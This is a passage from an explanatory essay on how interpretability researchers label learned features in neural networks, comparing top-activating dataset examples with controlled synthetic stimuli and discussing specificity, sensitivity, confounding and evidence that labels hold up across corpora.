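# Labelling learned features: top-activating dataset examples versus controlled synthetic stimuli

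## What a learned feature is and how it gets a label

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by looking inside it. In much of this work, researchers pick out a part of the network, find out what kind of input it responds to, and give it a short label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "Arabic script". Other people then rely on these labels. An auditor may treat activity in a part labelled "deception" as a warning sign, and an engineer may turn that part down to change what the model writes.

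There are two main ways to label a feature. The usual way is to run a large collection of real text or images through the network and examine the cases where the feature responds most strongly. The other, which is closer to a laboratory experiment, is to build inputs that differ in one known respect and measure how the response changes.

### Neurons and features

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that turns negative numbers into zero. The result, called the neuron's activation, measures how strongly the neuron responds to the current input. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so each of its neurons has one activation per token.

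Many neurons are hard to name because they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. In the image classifier Inception v1, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

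One proposed cause is superposition. A network has more things to represent than it has neurons, but most of them are absent from any given input. For example, a passage is rarely both Korean and an HTTP request. The network can therefore represent each thing by its own combination of neurons, and these combinations can overlap with little risk of confusion. This is still a hypothesis, and it's probably not the whole explanation, because Bricken and colleagues also describe a case with only one neuron, where there are no combinations to overlap. Suppose four situations, A to D, are equally common, each is followed by its own token, and the neuron can only be on or off. If the neuron is on for A alone, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise gives equal probability to three tokens. The average loss (the penalty for bad predictions, which training reduces) is then ¾ ln 3, or about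 0.8. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always gives equal probability to two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours a neuron that is on for two different situations, even though no single label fits it.

If the nameable things are combinations of neurons, the obvious move is to go looking for the combinations. The common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It has two halves, an encoder and a decoder:

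fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

x ≈ b + f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + … + fₙ(x) dₙ

Here x is the list of activations that one layer of the model produces at one token. The encoder (upper line) turns x into n new numbers fᵢ(x), one per feature, using learned weights wᵢ and offsets b and cᵢ; ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each feature has a direction dᵢ, which is a fixed pattern across the neurons. The decoder (lower line) approximates x by adding up these patterns, each multiplied by its fᵢ(x). Training penalizes both the error in this approximation and the total feature activation. The second penalty makes nearly all the fᵢ(x) zero at any given token, which is what "sparse" means.

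Bricken and colleagues turned a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features in this way. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to about 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. The SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, leaving up to 35% that no feature label could describe.

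The term "learned feature" covers both cases, a single neuron or an SAE direction, as long as someone treats it as a unit that responds to something nameable. The naming is a separate job. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, training an SAE produces directions without any words attached, and a person or a model has to supply the words afterwards. (Natural language autoencoders, a newer method, put an English description where the numerical code would be.)

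### Labels from top-activating examples

The standard procedure is simple enough to do by hand. A researcher runs a large body of text (a corpus) through the model, records the feature's activation at every token, and ranks the passages by their highest activation. A reader then looks at the top few passages, with the active tokens marked, and describes what they have in common. That description is the feature's label. Templeton and colleagues show examples from the 20 strongest inputs for each feature they discuss. For one feature, these include passages about a park next to the Golden Gate Bridge, a drive to see the bridge before sunset, and another bridge whose colour is compared with the Golden Gate's, so the feature is easy to label.

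But this procedure doesn't scale to hundreds of thousands of neurons when done by hand. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) replaced the human reader with GPT-4. The practice of having a language model write feature labels, now called auto-interpretation, largely descends from their work at OpenAI. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes their method. Bills and colleagues took 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each from the training data of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model than GPT-4. For each neuron, they found the five excerpts with the highest activations. They gave these to GPT-4 as a long list of tokens, each with its activation beside it, and GPT-4 wrote a short description.

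OpenAI labelled all 307,200 neurons this way and had GPT-4 score each label by predicting activations from it. According to OpenAI's summary page, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, more than 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI also acknowledged that these labels describe a correlation between text and activation, so even a high-scoring label could do very badly on text unlike the text it came from.

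Later pipelines keep the same outline but change the details, and some of these changes affect the quality of the labels. Lee and colleagues replaced the list of numbers with each excerpt as normal text, followed by its most active tokens. The average human rating rose from about 3.5 to 4.3 out of 5 when GPT-3.5 wrote the labels, but the format made no clear difference with GPT-4. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version for SAEs. It collects activations over 10 million tokens and gives Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, 40 excerpts of 32 tokens per feature, sampled from across the range of activations rather than only the top. They put the cost at $200 per million features.

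The corpus limits which features such a pipeline can label. In one SAE with 131,000 features per layer, Paulo and colleagues found that an average of 15% never activated in their 10 million tokens. With a corpus closer to the SAE's own training data, only 1% stayed inactive. Excerpt length is also a limit, because a feature that tracks something over several pages will look like noise in windows of 32 tokens. They expect their pipeline to handle such features badly.

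Most people who use feature labels look them up rather than run a labelling pipeline. The best-known public directory is Neuronpedia, an open-source platform created by the engineer Johnny Lin. In 2026 it offered more than five terabytes of activations, labels and related data, and a search across 50 million features and other directions. Each feature's page shows its top-activating examples, how often it activates, and the tokens it makes the model more likely to produce next. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, notes that researchers and auditors rely on these labels to understand, audit or steer a model. Steering means adding or removing a feature's direction while the model runs. Karne also notes that the default labeller for the features he studied was Gemini Flash Lite, one of Google's cheaper models.

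Labels can be very short. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* method shows the labelling model 24 tokens around the maximum activation and the ten output tokens that the feature promotes most. With this method, one language model labelled a feature in Google's Gemma 2 2B "con" and another labelled it "science/tech". The displayed passage contains the words "study population was non-consecutively included". Both labels fit it, since "con" is presumably the fragment of "consecutively" that activated the feature and "science/tech" is the sort of document it came from. But the two labels would lead a reader to expect very different things of the next passage. Johnny Lin and Joseph Bloom announced the site's turn to SAEs in *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research*. They wrote that top-activating examples "can be misleading", so they let visitors type in their own text and see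 how the feature responds.

### Labels from controlled stimuli

Typing in one's own text to test a feature is already a small experiment. The systematic version starts from a property the feature might respond to, rather than from a corpus. The experimenter builds a set of inputs that differ only in that property and measures the feature's activation on each.

Suppose a unit in a vision network seems to respond to slanted lines. The experimenter draws a line of fixed length, thickness, contrast and position, rotates it from 0° to 170° in steps of 10°, and records the activation at each of the 18 angles. This set of inputs is called a parametric sweep, and a plot of activation against angle is called a tuning curve. Unlike the word "slanted", the curve shows which angle the unit responds to most, how quickly the response falls off on either side, and whether there is a second peak. To find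 out whether thickness also matters, the experimenter holds the angle fixed and varies the thickness.

Neuroscientists worked this way long before deep networks existed. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) describe the method as taking one component, such as a neuron, and carefully mapping the inputs it responds to, aiming for a tuning curve when the property is continuous. Their main example is David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's Nobel Prize-winning discovery of neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges. They compare this to the discovery of neurons in artificial networks that respond to curves at particular orientations. Anthropic points out in *Decomposing language models into understandable components* that artificial networks are far easier to experiment on, because researchers can record every neuron at once and test the response to any input they like.

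Text is harder to work with, because most properties of a sentence don't come in degrees and it's hard to change one without disturbing others. Researchers can still learn a good deal by comparing contrasting inputs. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that was active on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a short Python program. Several labels fit that observation, so they wrote inputs to distinguish between them. The same bug in C and Scheme also activated the feature, which ruled out a label specific to Python. The same misspelling in English walking directions did not, so the feature was not a general typo detector. It was also active on code that had no typo but contained a division by zero. They concluded that the feature responds to a broad variety of errors in code.

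Karne found an unusually clean contrast in Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A fixed rule converts one into the other without loss, so two versions of a sentence can have the same words and differ only in script. The full design uses 300 sentences in four combinations of language and script. Each version comes with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length for comparison, which makes 3,600 texts in all. Varying the wording while keeping the meaning was harder than varying the script. Karne needed a language model to write the paraphrases and native speakers to check them, and the speakers passed only about 71% of the Serbian paraphrases without correction, compared with 96% of the English ones.

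### Three things called synthetic

Researchers call at least three kinds of input "synthetic", and evidence about one often doesn't apply to the others.

Drawn or templated sweeps are the kind described above. The experimenter sets the property, so its value is known for every input.

Feature visualization produces images by optimization. A program starts from something like random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's activation, until it can raise it no further. Although the image is artificial, it is more like a top-activating example than a sweep, in which a person chooses one property to vary and holds the rest fixed. The image shows an extreme of the response but not how the response varies.

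The most recent kind of synthetic stimulus is text written by a language model. To test a label, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit the label and had it put each into a sentence. This takes little work and can be used for labels that can't be drawn. But the sentences differ from one another in many uncontrolled ways, and their content depends on how a model interprets the label. Even for "years between 2000 and 2003", someone has to decide whether 2000 counts, and Huang and colleagues decided that it does.

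### Specificity and sensitivity

Testing a label requires reading it as a claim. Huang and colleagues use a strict reading, in which the neuron activates on all and only the inputs that the label describes. Either part of this claim, the "all" or the "only", can be false independently of the other, and each has its own measure.

- Specificity is the share of a feature's activations that fit the label. It is low when the feature is also active on other things.
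- Sensitivity is the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the feature. It is low when the feature misses cases. (Some researchers start from inputs that resemble the feature's known examples, which avoids depending on the label's wording.)

Specificity has a different meaning in medicine, where it is the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears. In machine learning, what we call specificity here is usually called precision, and sensitivity is usually called recall. Huang and colleagues reverse these names because they treat the label as a prediction about the neuron, so their "precision" is sensitivity and their "recall" is specificity.

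The Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues studied shows that a feature's specificity and sensitivity can differ. Arabic script is easy to recognize by its characters, so they could check every token automatically. It made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share ranged from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% where it was strongly active. The feature's sensitivity was less consistent. In a random sample, it was inactive on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic-script feature was active in exactly those places.

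Most labels can't be checked against a list of characters. To measure specificity, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations per feature from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the text). They had no comparable method for sensitivity, because it is hard to produce an unbiased sample of text about a concept. As a basic check, they took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature had the highest average activation in every one. They expected sensitivity to be harder to check for more abstract features. Such a feature may represent something narrower than its top examples show, in which case text that fits the label will often fail to activate it.

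## What each method can establish in principle

### Selection on the outcome

Choosing top-activating examples is what statisticians would call selecting on the outcome, because the researcher picks cases by the quantity that needs explaining. The resulting list shows what accompanies very high activation, but not what most of the feature's activations look like, since those rank too low to appear. It also contains no inactive passages, so a reader can't see whether the feature stays inactive on other text that fits the label. If the top passages have several things in common, the list doesn't show which of them matters.

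*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the problem with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron is active on the dogs and the cat, so the correct label is "pet". But "animal" also fits all three active images, so both labels get a perfect specificity of 1. Checking the inactive images reveals that "animal" is too broad, because the neuron is active on only three of the six animals, a sensitivity of 0.5. Measuring sensitivity alone would miss labels that are too narrow. The label "dog" gets a perfect sensitivity of 1 because both dogs activate the neuron, even though the label leaves out the cat.

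Adding some random inputs to the top examples often fails to reveal that a label is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues took the correct concept for a neuron, made it about twice as broad by counting random other inputs as examples of it, and checked whether the label's score fell. With inputs sampled uniformly, the correlation between concept and activation fell for 99.9% of neurons. When half the inputs came from the 0.2% with the highest activation and half were random, it fell for only about 60%. A rare concept is still rare after doubling, so a small random sample will usually contain none of the added cases.

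There is also a mathematical version of the argument. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, imagine someone who knows which input activates a unit most, which activates it least, and the activation on each (call these fₘₐₓ and fₘᵢₙ). This person wants to predict the activation on other inputs. Always guessing the halfway value gives an error of at most

(fₘₐₓ − fₘᵢₙ) / 2

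and they prove that, for a general neural network, no cleverer use of the two extreme inputs guarantees anything better. For any prediction rule, there is a unit with the same extremes on which the rule is wrong by at least this much somewhere. Their subject was feature visualization, but a dataset's top examples also sit at or near a maximum, so the gap is much the same. The theorem concerns guarantees, and a trained unit may behave far better than the worst case. For example, if someone knows that the activation changes only slowly from one input to a similar one, the extremes do become informative. So generalizing from top examples requires an assumption about the unit that the examples themselves can't supply.

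### Properties that occur together

Even a complete list of activations would leave the problem of confounding. Two properties may occur together so often in a corpus that nobody can separate their effects by reading it. For instance, most Hindi text is in the Devanagari script, so a feature for Hindi and a feature for Devanagari would have very similar top examples.

*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) separates script from language by romanizing text, or rewriting it in Latin letters. In Gemma 2 2B, the features associated with a language in romanized text overlapped little with those for the same language in its usual script, and hardly at all with those for English. A feature labelled "Hindi" from corpus examples may therefore depend heavily on the script.

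Selecting the top-activating examples can also create an association that the corpus doesn't have. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* describes this as collider bias, in which two unrelated things that both affect who enters a study can look related among the people in it. Suppose two unrelated properties can each activate a feature on their own, and their contributions add. The activation is highest where both are present, so the top examples will look like a single compound topic.

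### A worked example

In a hypothetical corpus of 1,000,000 passages, a feature is active on 1,000. The 20 that activate it most strongly all concern legal threats, so it gets the label "legal threats".

Someone then reads all 1,000 active passages and finds that only 300 concern legal threats, a specificity of 300/1,000 = 0.30. The whole corpus has 1,500 passages about legal threats, so the sensitivity is 300/1,500 = 0.20. Neither low score was apparent from the top 20 passages, which all concerned legal threats. If those 20 had been a random sample of the active passages, the chance of this would have been 0.3²⁰, or about 3 in 100 billion.

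The label has some basis, though. Legal threats make up 0.15% of the corpus but 30% of the activations, 200 times their share. Something connected with legal threats must be activating the feature, possibly the word "hereby", which appears in many of the active passages. To test this, an experimenter writes equal numbers of formal letters for each combination of topic and word, and records the share that activate the feature.

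| | With "hereby" | Without "hereby" |
|---|---|---|
| Legal threat | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| No legal threat | 0.94 | 0.02 |

The effect of the word is the average difference between the columns, and the effect of the topic is the average difference between the rows:

word: ½ [(0.96 − 0.04) + (0.94 − 0.02)] = 0.92

topic: ½ [(0.96 − 0.94) + (0.04 − 0.02)] = 0.02

The word "hereby" has the same effect in both rows, so the feature doesn't respond specifically to "hereby" inside threats. "Contains the word 'hereby'" is a much better label.

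But these rates apply only to the formal letters, which resemble the text that activates the feature far more than recipes or football reports do. If the bottom-right rate of 0.02 held across the corpus, the feature would be active on about 20,000 passages, not 1,000. The balanced design also raises the specificity of the old label, since legal threats account for 51% (1.00/1.96) of the activations among the letters, compared with 30% in the corpus. The experiment can therefore identify which property activates the feature, but measuring how often each case occurs requires the corpus.

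The table also doesn't explain why the top 20 examples were all legal threats if the topic hardly matters. The experimenter recorded only whether the feature was active, not how strongly, so the topic may still raise the activation once "hereby" is present. Alternatively, the corpus may contain 20 copies of one template letter. Recording the activation for each letter would help to decide between these explanations.

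### Where controlled stimuli fall short

The experiment worked because someone thought to vary "hereby". Otherwise, the experimenter might have compared threatening letters with friendly ones. The threatening letters would probably have contained "hereby" more often, so the result would have supported the wrong label. Even the better experiment does not show whether "herein" and "thereof" also activate the feature, because nobody varied them.

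Inputs generated from a label have a related bias towards labels that are too narrow, as Oikarinen and colleagues point out. If someone tests the pet neuron with generated pictures of dogs, all of them should activate it, and the label "dog" will pass because the test includes no cats to show that the neuron responds to them too.

Synthetic inputs may also be unlike anything the model saw in training. Karne notes that models rarely encounter romanized text, so romanizing a Hindi sentence makes it unnatural as well as changing its script. Comparing Hindi with Urdu avoids the unnatural text, but the two languages differ in vocabulary as well as script. Karne's Serbian sentences avoid both problems, and *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) uses Serbian for the same reason.

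A network can also process unnatural inputs differently from natural ones. Geirhos and colleagues compared natural images of a class with feature visualizations for the same class in Inception v1. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the two produced activations about as dissimilar as those for natural images of different classes. Feature visualizations are optimized images, and the network may process a plain drawn line more like a natural image. But brain research has similar cases. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) describes neural activity during active viewing that was anti-correlated with activity during passive viewing, the simpler laboratory condition.

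Victor (2026), in *Narrowing the gap between analytically convenient and naturalistic stimuli*, is less concerned about artificial stimuli. He argues that visual systems cope well with novel images, and that some computer-generated images drive neurons deep in the visual system more strongly than natural ones do. Such images have also exposed failures in models of those neurons. A unit's response to an odd stimulus is still a fact about the unit, but whether it carries over to ordinary inputs has to be checked.

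A full grid includes a stimulus for every combination of property values, so its size is the product of the number of values for each property (see *Overview of Full Factorial Design*, a guide from the statistics software maker JMP). Five properties with six values each require 6⁵ = 7,776 stimuli, or 77,760 texts if each is worded ten ways. A program can easily draw that many images, but texts need writing and checking.

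Varying one property at a time from a common starting point takes only 26 stimuli and is enough if the properties act independently. Victor warns that a nonlinear neuron may respond to a combination very differently from what its responses to the parts would predict, and this design would miss that. A compromise is to test every combination of values for each pair of properties while the other three stay at their starting values. This takes 276 stimuli and misses only effects that need three or more properties to change together.

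Real experiments tend to vary a few properties in combination. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reviews one by Nasr and colleagues, who looked for units that respond to the number of objects in an image. They combined 16 numbers with three image styles and made seven images for each combination, or 336 in all. They counted a unit as number-selective if its activation varied with number but not with style, and 3,601 of 37,632 units (9.6%) qualified. Testing so many units on so few images can produce false positives. If each unit had a 1% chance of passing by accident, about 376 would pass with no sensitivity to number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends checking such findings by running the same analysis on a network with random weights and seeing how much of the effect remains.

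### Finding a hypothesis and testing one

In the worked example, the experiment tested an idea that came from the corpus. The feature is active on only one passage in 1,000, so an experimenter who started by inventing texts would be unlikely to think of "hereby", whereas ranking the corpus finds active passages immediately. Victor makes the same point about neurons that respond to very few images. There are far too many possible images to search exhaustively, and using natural images makes it quicker to find ones that the neuron responds to. Random noise patterns work for some neurons early in the visual system but miss much of what later ones select for.

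Genetics makes a similar distinction between discovery and causal inference. *Polygenic risk scores in human genetics for study design discovery and translation* recommends studying unusual groups, such as people who stay healthy despite a high genetic risk, to make discoveries, but warns that associations within such a group are not necessarily causal. Geirhos and colleagues likewise recommend using feature visualization to explore a network, not to confirm a claim about it.

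In 1843, John Stuart Mill distinguished the method of agreement from the method of difference. The method of agreement looks for the one circumstance that all cases of a phenomenon share. The method of difference compares a case where the phenomenon occurs with an otherwise similar case where it doesn't. Reading top-activating examples uses the method of agreement, which fails when the cases share more than one circumstance, as passages of text nearly always do.

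A good test concentrates on inputs for which the rival labels make different predictions. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) applies this idea to neural networks as models of human vision. If two models make different predictions about an image, at least one of them must be wrong, whereas a model with the wrong mechanism can still do well on ordinary natural images. In the worked example, the letters that matter most are the threats without "hereby" and the harmless letters with it. Both labels predict activity for a threat with "hereby" and none for a harmless letter without it, so those two groups mainly check that the experiment is working. Choosing inputs this way also makes it unnecessary to test most of a large grid.

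The experimenter can also take these inputs from the corpus, for example by searching for wedding announcements that contain "hereby". This is a test because the experimenter chooses passages by their properties before looking at the activation. But a wedding announcement differs from a legal threat in many other ways, and only a constructed pair can hold most of them fixed.

### How much evidence a label needs

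Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, survey 138 studies of SAEs and set out what evidence different claims about a feature require. In shortened form, their table reads:

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description fits the feature | Selected activating examples only | Correct predictions on unseen positive and negative examples | Hard negatives and counterexamples; the description separates the feature from similar ones |
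| The feature predicts an outcome | Correlation in the training data | Held-out performance against a baseline | Generalization, calibration, matched supervision, checks for confounding or leaked data |
| The feature has a role in the model's computation | Features active together, or poorly controlled changes in behaviour | A targeted intervention has the predicted effect | Counterfactual texts, control of the SAE's reconstruction error, tests of other pathways |
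| The feature can control a task | A few selected successes | Improvement over a baseline, with side effects assessed | Matched baselines, robustness, persistence |

A hard negative is an input that closely resembles what the label describes but doesn't fit it. For the label "legal threats", one example is a legal letter that threatens nobody. By this standard, most labels in public directories rest on weak evidence until someone tests them, which seems right given how badly "legal threats" did.

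The moderate level for descriptions is too lax as it stands, because whether a test on unseen positives and negatives exposes a wrong label depends heavily on where those examples come from. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), for example, writes each label from the 10 sentences with the highest activation and uses 10 random inactive sentences as the negatives. In the invented corpus, the chance that even one of 10 random inactive passages concerns a legal threat is about 1.2%, so the wrong label would almost always pass on the negatives. If the positives came from just below the top 20, it would probably pass on those too. If they were a random sample of all 1,000 active passages, about seven in ten would contradict the label and expose the error.

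Hard negatives don't fully solve this. Suppose a language model writes the test texts and puts "hereby" into most of the legal threats but few of the harmless letters. The feature will then be active on the threats and mostly inactive on the hard negatives, and "legal threats" will pass at the stronger level. Lamsiyah and colleagues write that controls must preserve whatever should not matter under the claim. For instance, a feature for a grammatical contrast should keep tracking it when the words change. But their table lists confounding only under prediction, and it belongs under description as well, with matched pairs as the test. There is no agreed set of such tests yet, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists as an open question which stress tests would reliably detect a misleading interpretation.

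The stronger level is too strict in requiring a description to separate the feature from similar features, because a label can be accurate without being unique. For example, Bricken and colleagues studied an Arabic-script feature with a neighbour that also responded to Arabic script. The label "Arabic script" fails the requirement because it fits both features, but it's still a largely correct account of when the studied feature activates. Uniqueness matters much more to someone choosing which feature to steer than to someone who only wants to know what an active feature indicates.

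Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that a good score on a validation test doesn't show that the named property is the cause rather than a correlate, and that researchers should state the assumptions under which a causal claim follows. None of the 10 papers they audited had a section stating those assumptions. They report the same for another 30, but they coded those from titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section wouldn't appear, so the larger audit adds little.

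Whether a label needs to name the cause depends on how the label will be used. Someone estimating how many active passages in the same corpus are legal threats needs only the specificity, which is 0.30. An auditor who expects the feature to catch threats in new text needs the cause, because a threat without "hereby" would activate the feature only about 4% of the time.

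## What happens to a label when more of the data is read

Researchers can check a label without writing new text if they read more natural data, either top-activating examples from a different corpus or examples from the same corpus that activate the feature more weakly. Labels often do badly on both checks.

### The same neuron in four corpora

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues looked for meaningful neurons in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and they treated each number as the activation of one neuron. They ran four corpora through the model: 164,246 questions from the website Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 items from a random subset of Wikipedia, and 198,085 sentences from online novels.

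Neuron 221's top examples among the Quora questions were questions about what a particular song means. In the question-answering dataset, they began with a date and described an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Each list would support a confident label, but the three labels would have nothing obvious in common.

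To find out how typical this was, annotators read sentences in sets of ten and marked any property that at least three shared, such as a topic, a phrase or sentence length. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not whether the sentences were top-activating examples or a random selection. Some of the top-activating examples were for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of all 768 neurons.

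| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) |
| Highest activation of a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) |
| At random | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) |

The most worrying result in this table is that random directions produced patterns as often as real neurons did. A random direction is an arbitrary mixture of neurons, so we wouldn't expect it to represent anything in particular. A clear theme in a neuron's top ten examples is therefore very weak evidence that the neuron represents that theme.

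The patterns also differed between corpora, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. That average comes from a small sample, since annotators judged 25 sets across four corpora and so could have judged at most six neurons in all four.

Bolukbasi and colleagues used an automatic check to cover far more cases. For each neuron, they sorted the sentences of a corpus into five groups by activation. They then checked whether the frequency of each of 915 tokens, all common in all four corpora, rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of neuron–token pairs showed a steady trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% did so in all four, so between 6% and 8% of the trends in any one corpus were present in every corpus.

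That is still about four times the 0.5% expected if the trends were unrelated (the product of the four single-corpus rates), so BERT seems to have some directions with a stable meaning. But the tokens with the most consistent trends were mainly quotation marks and common words such as "can" and "is", which a reader of neuron 221's top examples would not have guessed.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three explanations for the illusion:

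- **Narrow corpora.** Each corpus covers a small part of English. A simple classifier could tell with high accuracy which corpus a sentence came from, using only BERT's 768 numbers. The most extreme sentences in any direction therefore differ between corpora.
- **Similar sentences lie close together.** BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers, so the ten sentences furthest along a direction may resemble one another whatever the direction represents. As a test, they measured how far a top sentence's distances to the other top sentences overlapped with its distances to its nearest neighbours. The overlap was 0.026 for sets with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without one. This difference supports the explanation, but both figures are very low on a scale that runs to 1, so they don't show that closeness accounts for most of the patterns.
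- **Annotator error.** People see patterns that aren't there, and some do so more than others. One annotator found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also considered whether unusual sentences caused the illusion. In the Quora corpus, the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest filled 48% of the places in the top-ten lists, and one question about a Dr. Dre lyric was a top example for 56 neurons. However, the illusion persisted when they left out the most distant 10% of sentences.

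Merging the corpora would often hide how a neuron's pattern changes between them. The ranges of a neuron's top ten activations in two corpora overlapped in only 38% of comparisons. In the other 62%, every top example from one corpus activated the neuron more strongly than every top example from the other, so a merged top-ten list would contain sentences from only one corpus. A reader has to rank each corpus separately to see the change.

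SAE features are supposed to be easier to label than BERT's neurons, and I know of no equally direct repetition on them.

The nearest equivalent is *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, which labelled and scored SAE features in two language models using four corpora: the Pile (a mixed collection close to the SAEs' training data), C4 (general web text), Wikipedia and code from GitHub. The features that scored well in one corpus mostly did not score well in the others, as they should if some features are easier to label. Stable differences between features accounted for 2% to 41% of the variation in scores, depending on the model and the scoring method. With one method, the ten best-scoring features in the Pile and in C4 overlapped less than two random selections would.

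Some features may be specific to one kind of text, but that can't easily explain a disagreement between two general collections. Sampling noise probably explains much of the disagreement, because drawing new examples from the same corpus often changed the scores just as much. The labels' wording also stayed similar throughout, by automatic measures. These results therefore show that a label's score depends on the corpus, which is a weaker finding than neuron 221's complete change of subject.

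One response is to write new labels for each corpus. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) recommends this to researchers who use SAEs to study their own collections of text, because ready-made labels come from different data and may fit theirs less well. This works when researchers make claims only about that collection, but it doesn't help an auditor who has to monitor new text.

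### Weaker activations in the same corpus

Templeton and colleagues kept to one corpus and examined examples further down the activation ranking. Claude 3 Opus rated the specificity of four features: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. For all four, the text fitted the label very well at high activations and steadily less well at lower ones. The bridge feature was weakly active on other bridges and San Francisco landmarks, and the transit feature on instructions about which through-holes to use for mechanical parts. Templeton and colleagues had chosen these features because their labels were straightforward, so the decline is unlikely to be limited to features that are hard to label.

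They suggest several possible reasons for the weak activations, with different consequences for the label. The activation may measure how confident the model is that the bridge is present, or how closely the text is related to it. In either case "Golden Gate Bridge" is roughly right, but the label should mention that the response is graded. The weak activations may instead be interference from other features, or a flaw in the SAE, and then no label would fit them. Finally, the label may be slightly wrong in a way that only shows at low activations. The landmarks suggest that relatedness is at least part of the explanation.

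How much this matters depends on how many of the activations are weak. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, the forum writer Robert_AIZI estimated from the published graph that fewer than 10% of the bridge feature's activations were strong enough for the label to fit. He argued that, by Anthropic's own ratings, the typical text that activates the feature is unrelated to the bridge. His figure is an estimate by eye, but the graph's shape makes the general point hard to dispute.

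Part of the problem is how researchers choose which examples to show. Templeton and colleagues sampled from evenly spaced intervals of activation, which gives the rare strong activations as much room as the common weak ones. Sampling by quantile, so that each group contains the same number of activations, would have shown mostly weak ones. To address this, Robert_AIZI suggested printing the share of activations that fall into each interval beside its examples.

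### Do weak activations matter?

Templeton and colleagues defend the label by arguing that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most, while very weak ones probably mean little. They also observe that setting small activations to zero can improve specificity without adding much error to the SAE's approximation.

The first part of this defence follows from how an SAE works, since an activation of 9 adds nine times as much of a feature's direction as an activation of 1. The effect on the output is also roughly proportional to the activation in a single-layer model, but not necessarily in a deeper one, where later layers can amplify or suppress the contribution.

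A feature can have a large effect on individual tokens that fit its label, even if those tokens account for only part of its total effect. Suppose a feature has 100 activations of strength 9 that fit its label and 900 of strength 1 that don't. Its specificity is 10% by count, but 50% (900/1,800) when activations are weighted by strength. Research on curve detectors in image models uses a similar weighting. Even with this weighting, the label leaves half of what the feature contributes unexplained.

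The main reply to the defence is that later layers receive the weak activations along with the strong ones, and the model may use them. Information about a coding error, for example, could be spread over weak activations of several features with unrelated labels, and a reader who looked only at strong activations would miss it. Nobody in this exchange showed that this happens. Templeton and colleagues have some evidence against it for their code-error feature. When they set it to minus five times its maximum, the model continued faulty code as if the fault weren't there, so the feature clearly affects how the model handles errors. However, setting a feature that low is a far bigger change than switching it off, and the result doesn't exclude a role for other features.

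A low error in the SAE's approximation doesn't show whether weak activations affect the model's output either, because a small change can have a large effect if later layers are sensitive to it. A better test would remove only the weak activations and measure how the model's output changes, across many features.

In the meantime, the answer depends on what the label is for. The label fits strong activations, so it suits someone who steers a model by setting a feature to ten times its maximum. But Robert_AIZI pointed out that an alarm on the code-error feature would go off for many things that aren't code errors, and that raising the threshold would miss some real errors. If an auditor uses a threshold, the label should include it, since the label is only accurate above that threshold.

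### Labels written from the whole range

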